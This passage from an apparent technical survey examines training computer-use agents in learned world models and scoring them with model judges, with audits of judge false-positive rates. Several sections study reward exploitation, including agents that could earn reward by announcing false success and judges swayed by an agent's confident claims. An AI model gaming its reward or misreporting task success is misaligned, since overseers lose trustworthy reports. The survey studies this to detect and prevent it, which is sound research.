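The third method has the model write code, usually HTML, which a browser renders. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats on phone screens. The code model scored 79 out of 100 for placing interface elements correctly, compared with 32 for a model that generated the image directly and often garbled the text. However, code can't reproduce photographs, so it suits a settings menu better than a task like choosing a picture to send.

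### DynaWeb's training loop

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent on predicted accessibility trees. The starting point was NNetNav, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained by imitation. The world model was GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on NNetNav's recorded episodes to describe how each action changes the page. During a rollout, the world model applies its description to the current tree to produce the next one.

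Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a page from a recorded expert episode, either at the start or partway through.
2. Let the agent reason and choose an action, and have the world model predict the next page. Continue for up to five steps, or until the world model predicts a final state.
3. Have a model decide whether the agent completed the task, for a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Replace a random half of the imagined episodes with recorded expert ones.
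5. Update the policy so that episodes with above-average rewards become more likely, with a limit on how much each update can change an episode's probability.

Ding and colleagues describe the reward as a model's self-assessment, which they assign to the world model in their introduction. If the same model predicts the pages and grades the result, a bias toward predicting success could affect both. In their formula for imagined rollouts, the world model also receives the task. A real shop has no access to a visitor's instructions, but a world model given the task might add the right product to the search results.

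The table gives each agent's average percentage success rate across sites. The WebVoyager averages for the comparison agents come from their published results for each site.

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting agent | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Go-Browse, imitation of successful exploration | 22.3 | 29.4 |
| WebRL, reinforcement learning on real episodes | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| World model used only to preview actions | 22.4 | 25.1 |
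| DynaWeb with an untrained world model | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| DynaWeb | 31.0 | 35.4 |

Ding and colleagues also tested a version in which the original GPT-oss-120b, without training as a world model, predicted the pages. The rest of the training was the same. The agent gained 5 percentage points on WebArena and almost nothing on WebVoyager, compared with 15 and 7 for the full system. The expert episodes alone therefore can't explain most of the full system's improvement, unless bad predictions cancelled out their benefit.

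DynaWeb's lead over WebRL is weaker evidence, because the two agents differed in their initial training as well as in where they practised. WebRL learned from episodes on actual websites, scored by a trained reward model. A fairer test would be to train the same NNetNav agent on the self-hosted WebArena sites and compare it with DynaWeb's agent. The difference would show how much prediction errors lowered DynaWeb's performance.

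### Rollout length and real episodes

Ding and colleagues varied the maximum length of the imagined rollouts, and success on real tasks peaked at about four to five steps. They explain that shorter rollouts often end before the agent can complete anything, while longer ones accumulate invented page content. Starting rollouts partway through expert episodes makes the short limit workable. Five steps from the home page would seldom be enough, since the agents that Xiao and colleagues tested took 12 to 19 steps on an average WebArena task.

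The peak fits the theory that transition errors add up over a rollout. The published error rates allow a rough estimate of how quickly. About 36% of recorded actions opened a substantially different page, and the world model's prediction was completely wrong in about 12% of those cases. For smaller changes, it matched the recorded description 97% of the time. If every mismatch counts as a serious error, about 6% of predictions contain one. If errors are also independent, at least one serious error would occur in 28% of five-step rollouts, 47% of ten-step rollouts and 72% of twenty-step rollouts.

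These rates come from predictions that started from real pages, and errors are probably more common when the model continues from its own predictions. The rates are also averages, so they can't replace the worst-case error in the formula for the safe horizon.

Longer rollouts could also hurt training for reasons unrelated to exploitation. With one reward at the end, it's harder to tell which of twenty actions earned it, even in a perfect simulator. Random prediction errors could slow learning too. If exploitation were the cause, success in the world model should keep rising with longer rollouts while success in the real environment falls, but Ding and colleagues report only the latter.

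The paper's experiment on real data is more direct evidence of harm. Agents trained only on imagined rollouts tended to do worse than the imitation-trained baseline. Agents trained with about 40% real expert episodes did much better than the baseline, and adding more real episodes brought diminishing returns. If the baseline is NNetNav, the agent they started from, then training purely in the world model lowered the true return. The agent's score in the world model probably rose, since training optimises it, but the paper doesn't report that score, so the result doesn't prove exploitation.

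Expert episodes show the policy the pages that really followed each action, and they can also reduce the influence of false successes on the update. Suppose a group has eight imagined episodes, and the model gives seven a reward of 0 and wrongly gives the other a reward of 1. The false success is 0.875 above the group's average. If expert episodes with a reward of 1 replace four of the failures, the false success is only 0.375 above the average. This protection disappears if every imagined episode gets a false success, because all eight rewards are then equal and the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

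### WM-R1 and training without real screens

In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained phone agents without an emulator or expert episodes, and the agents improved. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL as policies. Their frozen world model, Code2World-8B, writes HTML that a browser renders as a screenshot. They chose 2,000 tasks that the untrained agent completed between 5% and 80% of the time.

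The agent can call the world model while it reasons. In one example, it considers a tap, but the predicted screen shows no change because the tap missed the search bar. It then simulates a tap further left, sees that the search bar becomes active, and performs that tap.

The paper is inconsistent about how long the rollouts are. The main text describes episodes of up to 15 steps in which every new screen comes from the world model. But the algorithm in the appendix marks a rollout as complete as soon as the agent commits to an action, and it calls the world model only for previews. In that version, training is one-step, because the agent previews some options, chooses one action and gets a reward.

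Two other figures suggest that rollouts were short. Calls to the world model fell from about 4.2 per rollout to 1.8 during training, which is too few for episodes of up to 15 steps unless the count excludes screens that follow committed actions. The paper also attributes about five hours of training to the world model, but even at these call rates, 15 passes over 2,000 tasks with eight rollouts each would need about 640,000 predicted screens. At the reported 1.1 seconds per screen, one world model would take 196 hours to produce them. Parallel processing could explain some of the difference, or each pass may have covered only some of the tasks.

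GPT-4o decides whether the agent succeeded, based on the instruction, a recorded reference solution, the agent's actions and the final predicted screenshot. Its decisions matched the majority of three human raters on 93.5% of 200 test episodes. Smaller parts of the reward depend on the number of steps and calls to the world model.

The reference solution may be why training on predicted screens alone worked here but not in Ding and colleagues' experiment. A policy can't easily earn the reward by steering towards a false confirmation page if its actions also have to match a solution that worked on a real phone. But GPT-4o may then reject a correct route that differs from the recorded one.

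The reward for episode length also discourages quitting early. A failed attempt that uses 20% of its step budget loses 0.41, while one that uses the whole budget loses 0.05.

The table gives the success rates of agents based on 7-billion-parameter models on AndroidWorld, in per cent.

| Agent | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, before training | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with previews at test time | 28.7 |
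| MobileGUI-RL, trained on a live emulator | 30.0 |
| UI-R1, trained on recorded data only | 30.8 |
| WM-R1 without reasoning | 34.6 |
| WM-R1 | 39.8 |

WM-R1 completed about 11 more of the 116 tasks than the agent trained on a live emulator, and it trained in 11.2 hours instead of 36.5 on the same type of GPU. But WM-R1 can also call its world model for previews during the test. These previews raised the untrained model's score by 6.3 percentage points, so they could account for much of the lead.

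Predicted screens may not have contributed most of the improvement, since the version without reasoning gained 12.2 of the full system's 17.4 points. The agent calls the world model while reasoning, so this version presumably makes no calls. If, as stated in the appendix, predicted screens appear only in previews, this version received none in training either. In that case, most of the benefit came from rewards based on reference solutions, and reasoning and previews together added about five points.

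AndroidWorld scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Han and Qian report 28.5% for an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, which their training raised to 44.5%. Xu and colleagues report 40.1% and 57.2% for the same untrained model in two agent frameworks. WM-R1's results are therefore hard to compare with those of live-trained agents in other papers.

WM-R1's training curves provide some evidence against serious exploitation. The average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.52 over 15 passes, and success on AndroidWorld rose with it, from 22.4% to 39.8%. But the rollouts may have been only one step long, the judge had a reference solution, and a KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, so the policy may have had little opportunity for exploitation.

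Raising the maximum episode length from 10 to 15 and then 20 steps increased success from 37.2% to 39.8% and then 40.1%. If rollouts usually ended after one committed action, this result provides little evidence about prediction errors, even though it appears to contradict the DynaWeb result.

### Imitating filtered episodes

Developers can also generate imagined episodes once, discard the apparent failures and train an agent to imitate the rest. This limits exploitation because the policy can't keep finding new errors in the world model as it learns, but failed episodes that look successful can still pass the filter.

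Xiao and colleagues trained agents on episodes generated inside WebWorld. A language model first turned specific tasks, such as booking a flight to a given city, into vague ones. An agent acted on these inside WebWorld, and a language model wrote a new specific task to fit each episode. The agent then attempted the new tasks, and the team kept 8,000 successful episodes. Training on them raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on WebArena from 9.8% to 20.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 15.1% to 24.3%. On MiniWob++, a set of small web tasks, the 8B model's score rose from 49.4% to 59.3% and the 14B model's from 54.9% to 63.2%.

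The filter worked despite WebWorld's optimism. Suppose an agent would truly succeed on 10% of the tasks, and the world model shows success in 90% of those cases and in 20% of the others. Then two-thirds of the episodes that pass the filter are false successes. These episodes can still be useful to imitate, because they may include many sensible searches and clicks before the false ending.

The agents also didn't learn to stop early. Qwen3-8B's WebArena episodes lengthened from an average of 15.2 steps to 19.3, although imitating episodes that succeed too easily might have been expected to shorten them.

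Xu and colleagues found a clearer case of an agent learning a world model's mistakes. They started with instructions and first screens from AndroidControl, a phone dataset, and let Qwen3-VL-8B act in screens that their code model predicted. They then trained the agent on the episodes that passed a GPT-5.4 filter. On real AndroidControl screens, the share of correct steps fell from 40.2% to 28.7%, and click accuracy from 39.4% to 20.7%.

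The trained agent's clicks clustered around the horizontal centre of the screen. The world model had systematically simplified page layouts and moved buttons towards the centre, so the agent learned to click there. Those clicks worked in the predicted screens but often missed on a real phone.

On AndroidWorld, however, the same agent improved from 40.1% to 45.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had become better at planning, which matters more for finishing a task than for matching a recorded click. With longer training the score fell back to 41.6%, which they attribute to overfitting to episodes that the original agent had collected. Five points is about six tasks, so both changes could be due to chance. The loss in click accuracy is too large to be chance, and it has a visible cause.

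The centred clicks are better described as a result of distribution shift between predicted and real screens than as exploitation. They resemble exploitation in that they work in the stand-in and fail outside it. But the agent was imitating fixed episodes instead of searching for higher reward, and success on whole tasks didn't fall.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends text-based world models to seven domains. It uses the model both as a separate simulator in which agents practise and as the starting point for an agent, so that learning to predict the results of actions prepares the model to choose them. The second use should leave less room for exploitation, provided that later training takes its rewards from real environments. The agent could still inherit false beliefs about how software behaves, but training would not reward it for finding them.

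### False screens and misread screens

An imagined episode can earn an undeserved reward when either the world model or the judge makes a mistake. In the earlier example of paying without an address, the world model might wrongly predict a confirmation page, which the judge then reads correctly. Or the world model might correctly predict an error message asking for an address, and the judge might overlook it.

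Both mistakes produce the same reward, so a developer can't tell them apart from the training curve. The developer could replay the agent's actions in a real test environment and show the judge the final screen. If the judge accepts the predicted screen but rejects the real one, the world model is the likely cause. If the two screens match and the judge accepts both although the site recorded no order, the mistake is in the judge. This check requires a safe test environment for at least a sample of tasks.

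Xu and colleagues saw signs of both failures when agents used predictions to choose between actions, without further training. On typing and text-editing tasks, the rendered screens sometimes missed small changes and led the judge to overestimate progress. Code-based previews lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success on AndroidWorld's hard tasks from 24.6% to 10.5%, while short text descriptions raised it to 35.5%. There are few hard tasks, so these figures are imprecise.

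The second failure probably also explains why a judge that read text predictions tended to give high scores to waiting. The share of steps on which Gemini 3 Flash chose the right type of action fell from 77.2% to 64.2%. Waiting usually leaves the screen mostly unchanged, which is easy to predict, so the mistake was more likely in the scoring than in the prediction. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to wait whenever it was unsure, and a more accurate world model wouldn't prevent this.

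Xiao and colleagues varied the world model and the scorer separately on MiniWob++. With GPT-4o as the scorer, replacing GPT-5 with WebWorld as the world model raised success from 64.5% to 65.5%. Keeping WebWorld and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the scorer raised it to 67.5%. This suggests that the scorer matters at least as much as the world model, although the standard error on these tasks is about two percentage points.

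The remedy for false screens is shorter rollouts and more real transitions, but misread screens require a better judge. Giving the judge a reference solution, as Han and Qian did, can help with both problems because the actions are evidence that doesn't depend on the predicted screen.

### Penalties and stops under uncertainty

Researchers in robotics developed another remedy, which is to make the policy avoid situations where the world model is unsure. In 2020, Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward:

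r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u estimates the world model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice u comes from an ensemble, several world models trained on the same data from different random starting points. In the same year, Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced MOReL, which uses disagreement within an ensemble to classify state-action pairs as known or unknown. A rollout that reaches an unknown pair stops with a low reward. Both groups tested their methods on simulated robots.

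In the earlier example of a shop that requires an address, the careful policy succeeded 85% of the time in the world model and the hasty one 95%. Suppose the total uncertainty is 0.1 for the careful policy and 0.3 for the hasty one. With λ = 1, their penalised scores are 0.75 and 0.65, so training now favours the careful policy. MOReL would have the same effect if the ensemble disagreed enough about paying without an address.

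An ensemble can't reveal a systematic error that all its members share, as is also the case with value models trained on the same log. For example, an optimistic bias from filtering would affect every model, so u could stay close to zero.

Disagreement between models is also harder to measure for computer screens than for a robot's joint angles. Two predicted shop pages may differ in every advertisement and still lead to the same next action, while a difference in one ticked box may change it. Guan and colleagues' comparison of agents' choices could be adapted to check whether an agent would act the same way on each model's prediction. An ensemble would also take a lot of compute, since each copy of DynaWeb's world model has about 120 billion parameters.

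DynaWeb, WM-R1 and WebWorld don't use ensemble penalties or stops. DynaWeb limits rollouts to five steps, which is a cruder safeguard because it treats every action alike. At the published error rates, five small page changes in a row would contain a serious error about 14% of the time, compared with 47% for five full page loads. Limiting page loads instead of steps might allow long rollouts when the agent is filling in a form, but still end them early when it moves quickly from page to page.

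## Audits of judges and predicted screens without training on them

Most of the training experiments report how often the finished agent succeeded but not how the stand-in scored it during training, so they seldom show which part of the stand-in misled the policy. Audits examine the parts directly. Researchers compare a model's outputs with human labels or real outcomes, or they replace one part of the system with a perfect version and measure how much the agent improves. If perfect predictions of the next screen barely help an agent, a better world model won't help much either until something else improves.

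### Replacing the world model with real screens

An agent that previews its actions needs a world model to predict the next screens and a judge to compare them. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such an agent would gain from perfect predictions. At each step a policy proposed three actions, and a judge (the same model with a different prompt) chose one. The judge saw either nothing of what would follow each action, a text description of the predicted outcome, or real screenshots of the actual outcome.

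To get the real screenshots, they saved the virtual machine's full state, including memory and disk, and restored it in a separate copy for each action. The policy could then continue in each copy, for up to three steps in total. After the judge chose a branch, the live machine carried out only that branch's first action. About 1% of the copied states differed from what happened on the live machine, mostly because a web page's colours or advertisements had changed. For the text predictions, they re-implemented the method that Mei, Guo and colleagues introduced in *R-WoM* (2025), in which a language model describes the coming steps.

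The agents attempted 360 OSWorld tasks, each with a tutorial. Annotators had found 110 of the tutorials on the web and checked each one by completing its task. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 after searching the web. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed within 50 steps when the policy and the judge both had the tutorial and the predicted futures extended three steps ahead. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

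| Model | No future | Predicted text | Real screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 ± 1.9 | 39.3 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.4 ± 3.6 | 52.3 ± 0.6 | 58.0 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0 ± 1.2 | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.6 |

With real futures, the 32B model completed about two more tasks out of 360 and the 27B model about five more, but neither gain was statistically significant. On 169 tasks in scientific software, the gains were 2.2 and 1.6 percentage points, also not significant. The predicted text lowered the scores of the two weaker models.

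Without tutorials, real futures did help the 32B model, the only one Nguyen and colleagues tested this way. Showing it two real steps ahead raised its success rate from 43.8% to 48.0% with a limit of 15 steps, and from 47.4% to 50.6% with a limit of 50. Showing it one real step ahead made almost no difference (44.7% and 46.8%). The tutorial helped more than either, raising the success rate without any future from 47.4% to 57.4% with the 50-step limit.

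A task in Celestia, a planetarium program, shows when a preview is useful. The agent had five steps to travel to Neptune, and its tutorial listed pressing G, double-clicking and right-clicking as equivalent. Only the right-click worked, because the tutorial had left out a click that the other two needed first. Without previews, the agent pressed G and ran out of steps. With previews, it tried all three on copies of the machine and chose the right-click.

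To find out why perfect futures helped so little, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. Most commonly, the policy and judge were wrong about whether the current screen already satisfied the instruction, which often ended the task too early. The second most common cause was that the judge failed to identify which future made progress. In one case it recommended more scrolling despite writing that the real future screen showed no progress. Gemini's choice of main cause matched the human label in 90% of a small set of examples, so the ranking of causes is plausible but not precise.

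No predicted screenshot can be more accurate than a real one, but this experiment doesn't establish the most that look-ahead can achieve. No preview can help when all three proposed actions are bad, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. All three models belong to the Qwen family, and none was trained to compare futures. A judge trained to do so might gain more from the same screenshots.

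The experiment also tests how an agent chooses actions at run time, without training a policy on the predicted screens or the judge's choices. Accurate prediction could matter much more in training, where a policy can learn behaviour from a world model's mistakes, as happened with the agent that learned to click the centre of the screen. The finding about judges is more likely to carry over to training, because a policy trained on predicted screens also depends on a judge to recognise when a task is complete.

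### How predictions degrade over longer horizons

Mei and colleagues proposed R-WoM because they believed language models predict the next screen well but lose accuracy over longer sequences. They tested three models on tasks from WebArena and OSWorld. In the first test, a model was given a screen and an action and had to choose which of two candidate screens came next. In the second, it had to write a complete plan for a task, which a Claude model compared with a tutorial. In the third, it was given two sequences of three screens, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt, and had to choose the more promising one.

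| Model | Next screen | Full plan | Full plan with tutorial | More promising sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0% | 65.0% | 95.0% | 86.7% |

The drop from the first column to the second is weak evidence about the effect of horizon, because the tests differ in more than length. Guessing would score 50% on a choice between two screens, but there is no such baseline for a plan written from scratch. A model can also write a bad plan because it doesn't know the procedure, even if it could correctly predict the result of each step. The large gain from tutorials suggests that not knowing the procedure was a major cause of the bad plans. The planning scores are all multiples of 5%, so they may come from as few as 20 tasks.

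Nguyen and colleagues varied the horizon more directly. With one, two and three steps of predicted text, the 32B model completed 54.0%, 51.5% and 52.3% of tasks, so success didn't fall steadily. But its shortfall compared with real screenshots was 3.5 percentage points at one step, 6.2 at two and 5.7 at three. For the 8B model, the shortfall was 2.9, 6.2 and 8.2 points. The 27B model did about equally well with predicted text and real screenshots at every length. This pattern is consistent with errors building up over a rollout in the weaker models, although results vary widely between runs, and the predictions were text while the real observations were images.

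Mei and colleagues reported that R-WoM achieved relative improvements of up to 23.4% over earlier methods on part of OSWorld. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the original study never compared R-WoM with a judge that had the tutorial but no predictions. In the new experiment, such a judge did at least as well as R-WoM. This suggests that most of R-WoM's improvement came from the tutorials and the judge's choices rather than from predicted screens.

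### How often judges accept failures

A judge produces a false positive when it accepts a failed attempt and a false negative when it rejects a successful one. Accuracy combines both kinds of error into one number, so judges with similar accuracy can provide very different rewards.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, compared two common judge designs on 500 desktop tasks that Qwen3-VL-Plus had attempted. The judge from ZeroGUI, a system for training agents without human labels, describes the screenshots one by one before reaching a verdict, and combines several verdicts by vote. WebJudge, in the version that Bu and colleagues describe, lists the milestones the task requires, summarises what changed between screenshots, and then checks the changes against the milestones.

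ZeroGUI's judge agreed with human annotators on 76.6% of attempts and WebJudge on 90.0%. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 66.5% and 77.3%. (The paper's text gives WebJudge's as 77.42%, but only the 77.27% in its table is possible with 50 errors in 500 verdicts.)

These figures also reveal which errors each judge made. If TP is the number of successes a judge accepted, then

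F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors).

ZeroGUI's judge made 117 errors, so it must have accepted 116 successful attempts. WebJudge made 50 errors and accepted 85. Because both judged the same attempts, WebJudge must have rejected at least 31 successful ones.

| | ZeroGUI's judge | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 116 | 85 |
| Successes rejected | 0–19 | 31–50 |
| Failures accepted | 98–117 | 0–19 |
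| Share of failures accepted | 27–30% | at most 5% |

WebJudge is more accurate and much stricter. Its true agreement with people may be a little lower than 90%, because the annotators were checking the judges' verdicts and may have been influenced by them.

The prompt accounts for part of ZeroGUI's leniency. *CUARewardBench* (2025) contains 272 OSWorld attempts with human verdicts, about half of them successes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model that ZeroGUI uses, accepted 35% of the failures and 81% of the successes with ZeroGUI's prompt. With a stricter prompt, which also required it to find redundant steps and the first error, it accepted 18% of the failures and 69% of the successes. Its accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 75%.

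In the largest comparison, *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts from the web, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Each judge read the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. False positives outnumbered false negatives three to one across all judges, and about two to one for the strongest.

The table shows four of these judges and OS-Shepherd-35B, which Sun and colleagues trained. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give the share of accepted attempts that would be real successes if the agent succeeded 10% or 50% of the time.

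| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Genuine at 10% success | Genuine at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 11.1% | 48% | 89% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 13.8% | 41% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 12.8% | 41% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 31.0% | 26% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 53.7% | 17% | 65% |

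Claude Haiku 4.5 is only 3.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, but it accepts less than half as many failures. The 10% column is more relevant to a weak agent at the start of training. Even with the most accurate judge, about half of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

These rates don't transfer directly to other experiments. GPT-4o was also the judge in VEM's live test, where it accepted none of the untrained GPT-4o agent's roughly 94 attempts, a count inferred earlier. If it had accepted 31% of failures there, it would have accepted about 29 attempts. The rate depends on the tasks, the prompts and how obvious the failures are, so a judge needs to be tested on the tasks and agent it will score.

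### Why judges believe failed agents

Sun and colleagues varied the judges' input to see what influenced the verdicts. Changing which screenshots a judge saw moved average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. The researchers conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so judges often accept a confident but false claim of success at the end.

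The text is useful, since accuracy falls without it. But removing only the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. A policy in training can easily learn to write more convincing reasoning, but the record of its clicks is harder to fake. Removing the reasoning may therefore be worth the small loss in accuracy when the verdict is used as a training reward, though Sun and colleagues didn't test this in training.

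*CUARewardBench* also examined 53 errors that GLM-4.5V, the best-performing model it tested, made with the stricter prompt. Nineteen were mistakes in reasoning, 16 were misread screens, nine were misunderstood actions and eight came from a lack of knowledge about the software. For example, an agent asked to strike through a line left out its last few characters, and the judge failed to detect this. Another agent magnified the whole screen when the user had asked for larger text, and the judge failed to account for Ubuntu's separate settings for the two.

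Judging single steps is harder. On 346 steps that annotators chose as important, the same judge accepted 66% of the good actions and 32% of the bad ones. With a prompt that showed only the episode up to that step, it accepted 89% of the good actions and 56% of the bad ones. The annotators deliberately picked bad actions that looked reasonable, so the judge probably does better on ordinary steps. These results are still relevant to value models because VEM trained its value model on a judge's step labels, and a value model must also score an action without seeing what follows.

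Some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 attempts that had seemed successful in AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark of web attempts labeled by humans, and found that eight had failed. In one, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 278 tasks, selected to be difficult, on which a human expert reached only 80.3% precision and 84.1% recall. On cases like these, a small difference between two judges' scores may mean little.

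### Why false positives matter more in training

Suppose that a behaviour truly succeeds with probability q, and that the judge accepts a share r of its successes and a share f of its failures. Its expected reward is

rq + f(1 − q) = f + (r − f)q.

If r and f are the same for every behaviour and r is larger than f, a higher success rate always earns a higher reward. The judge's errors then weaken the signal and slow learning, but they don't change which behaviour earns the most reward. The danger is a kind of failure that the judge accepts unusually often.

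If a judge has r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 for most behaviour, an agent that works through a task properly and succeeds 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.42. If the agent could instead open a plausible page and announce success, it would never complete the task, but the judge would accept the result half the time. The expected reward would then be 0.5, so training would favour this behaviour.

A judge with no false positives can't cause this, because a behaviour that always fails would always earn 0. False negatives still waste successful attempts, and if the judge consistently rejects one valid method, the policy learns to avoid it. But every behaviour that training reinforces would complete the task at least some of the time.

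False negatives can also make false positives easier to exploit. Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time when it works properly, and the judge accepts a false announcement of success 30% of the time and other failures 2% of the time. If the judge accepts 90% of real successes, working properly earns an average reward of 0.37, more than the 0.30 from the false announcement. If it accepts only 60%, working properly earns 0.25, and the false announcement pays better. Making a judge stricter therefore helps only if it reduces the acceptance rate for exploitable failures by at least as large a proportion as the rate for real successes.

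*CUARewardBench* treats the reliability of negative verdicts as equal in importance to that of positive ones, because reinforcement learning also updates the policy on low-scoring attempts. That is a good reason to measure both errors. False negatives probably have more effect on how quickly an agent learns, but only false positives can teach it to fail.

### What an audit of ordinary behaviour can miss

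The judge that filters training data in *CUA-Universe* has one of the best audit results. Three annotators rescored 960 attempts across 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 attempts the judge had accepted, they rated 475 as full successes and five as partial successes. Of the 480 it had rejected, they rated 25 as full successes. Agreement between the judge and the annotators was 97.0% when weighted by how often the judge accepts attempts in practice.

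Even with this result, the judge could still have an exploitable error. Suppose one accepted attempt in 500 is a kind of failure that the judge always accepts. A random sample of 480 accepted attempts would include no examples of it about 38% of the time. If that kind of failure were easier to produce than success, a policy trained directly against the verdict could make it common, as with the premature declarations in the Newegg example.

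The attempts in these benchmarks come from agents that hadn't trained against the judges under test. The audits therefore measure the judges' average error on those agents' behaviour, but not how large the error could be on behaviour that an agent learns because the judge scores it highly. A larger sample would detect rarer errors, but it couldn't include behaviour that no existing agent produces.

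Sun and colleagues' harder test set gives a rough idea of how many more failures judges accept when the attempts are selected to be hard. It contains 284 attempts, mostly ones on which human annotators had disagreed, and 70% are failures. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of these failures, up from 11% on the full set, and GPT-4o accepted 83%, up from 31%. The best accuracy was 69.7%, about what a judge would score by rejecting everything. A policy, however, would search for whatever its own judge accepts, not for attempts that divide people. Its failures might look obviously wrong to a person, or might be less convincing than these if training is short.

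### Making judges harder to fool

Using a better judge is expensive. At list prices, judging the 1,019 attempts once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents each. If WM-R1's training had covered all 2,000 tasks in each of its 15 passes, with eight attempts per task, it would have needed 240,000 verdicts, costing about $24,000. Shorter attempts would cost less to judge.

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd as a cheaper alternative. They collected verdicts from several strong judges and kept the roughly 85% of attempts on which the judges largely agreed. They then trained in two stages, the second aimed at false claims of success. The 35B version costs 30 to 60 times less than the leading commercial judges. It accepts 14% of failures on the full set but 40% on the hard set. As with ensembles of world models, a mistake shared by all the judges would go undetected, and the new judge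 would learn it.

Combining judges during training has the same weakness. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best one, because they tended to fail on the same attempts. *CUARewardBench* gives a verdict only when three judges agree. By its published rates, they agreed on about 178 of the 272 attempts. They accepted about nine of the 133 failures, while GLM-4.5V alone with the stricter prompt accepted about 22. *CUARewardBench* didn't test this method in reinforcement learning, and it warns that the discarded attempts might include especially useful ones.

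Refitting the judge on the current policy's episodes addresses selection more directly. Developers would label a sample of the attempts the judge recently accepted, add the false positives to its training data, and retrain it before continuing. This suits a trained judge, such as the reward model that scored WebRL's episodes, better than a commercial model that developers can only query. Exploitation also becomes easier to detect as it spreads. If a new kind of failure makes up 5% of accepted attempts, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example.

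Labelling is the most time-consuming part of an audit. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on their 1,019 attempts, or 47 minutes each, with three annotators per attempt and further review of disputed cases. Labelling 50 new attempts to that standard would take about 39 hours per round. One annotator working alone would be much quicker but miss more of the failures that look like successes.

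A judge can also look for evidence missing from the agent's screenshots. In one case from *CUARewardBench*, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, and no screenshot showed the file size. A script or a second agent could check the file's properties. Missing information caused only one of the 53 errors, but direct checks could also have caught some of the 16 misread screens. On self-hosted software, the second agent could work in a copy of the virtual machine, like the ones Nguyen and colleagues made for their previews, so its checks wouldn't disturb the original.

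Such checks need a real machine that still holds the result. They are impossible for old logs, because the devices have since changed, and for predicted screens, because the files shown do not exist. A world model could predict what a properties window would show, but that prediction might repeat a mistake from the previous screen.

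## Cases in which a policy exploited a learned signal

Audits can't cover behaviour that only training would produce, so evidence of exploitation has to come from training runs in which researchers tracked both the stand-in's score and real success. There are clear cases from a video game, a text generator and a robot task, but none yet from published experiments on computer-use agents.

### What would prove exploitation

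The basic evidence is a plot of proxy return and true return against the amount of optimisation, measured in training steps or in KL divergence from the starting policy. If the policy is exploiting the stand-in, the proxy return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls.

The two lines need separate scales because a small rise in proxy return can accompany a large drop in success rate. In the Newegg example, the policy's proxy return rose by about 0.04 while its success rate fell from 72% to 4%.

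The true return has to be measured by an evaluator that supplied neither the rewards nor the labels used to train the reward model. Otherwise, the learned reward and the measured return can both rise because of the same error. Testing on new tasks doesn't solve this problem if the evaluator that supplied the rewards or labels also scores those tasks.

One measurement at the end of training isn't enough, since a policy may improve for 500 updates and then lose the gain over the next 500. Because of noise, two independent measurements on 96 tasks, with a success rate near 50%, have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Repeating the training run several times would help.

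Researchers should also vary the strength of optimisation, for example by changing the number of candidate actions or the KL penalty. The gap between the learned score and the true reward should widen as the policy optimises harder. A second policy, trained the same way on the true reward, would show whether the algorithm is unstable even without a faulty score. Digi-Q's REINFORCE experiment lacked this control, so either a faulty score or an unstable algorithm could explain its large KL divergence and lower success rate.

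*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) plots two reasoning tasks on which training accuracy rises sharply while test accuracy stagnates or fluctuates. The paper attributes the gap to loopholes, such as guessing among the choices without correct reasoning, but a model that overfitted by memorising its training problems would produce similar curves. In general, researchers can separate the two causes by measuring true success on the training tasks as well as on new ones, and by identifying the behaviour that earns the undeserved score.

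### Computer-use agents
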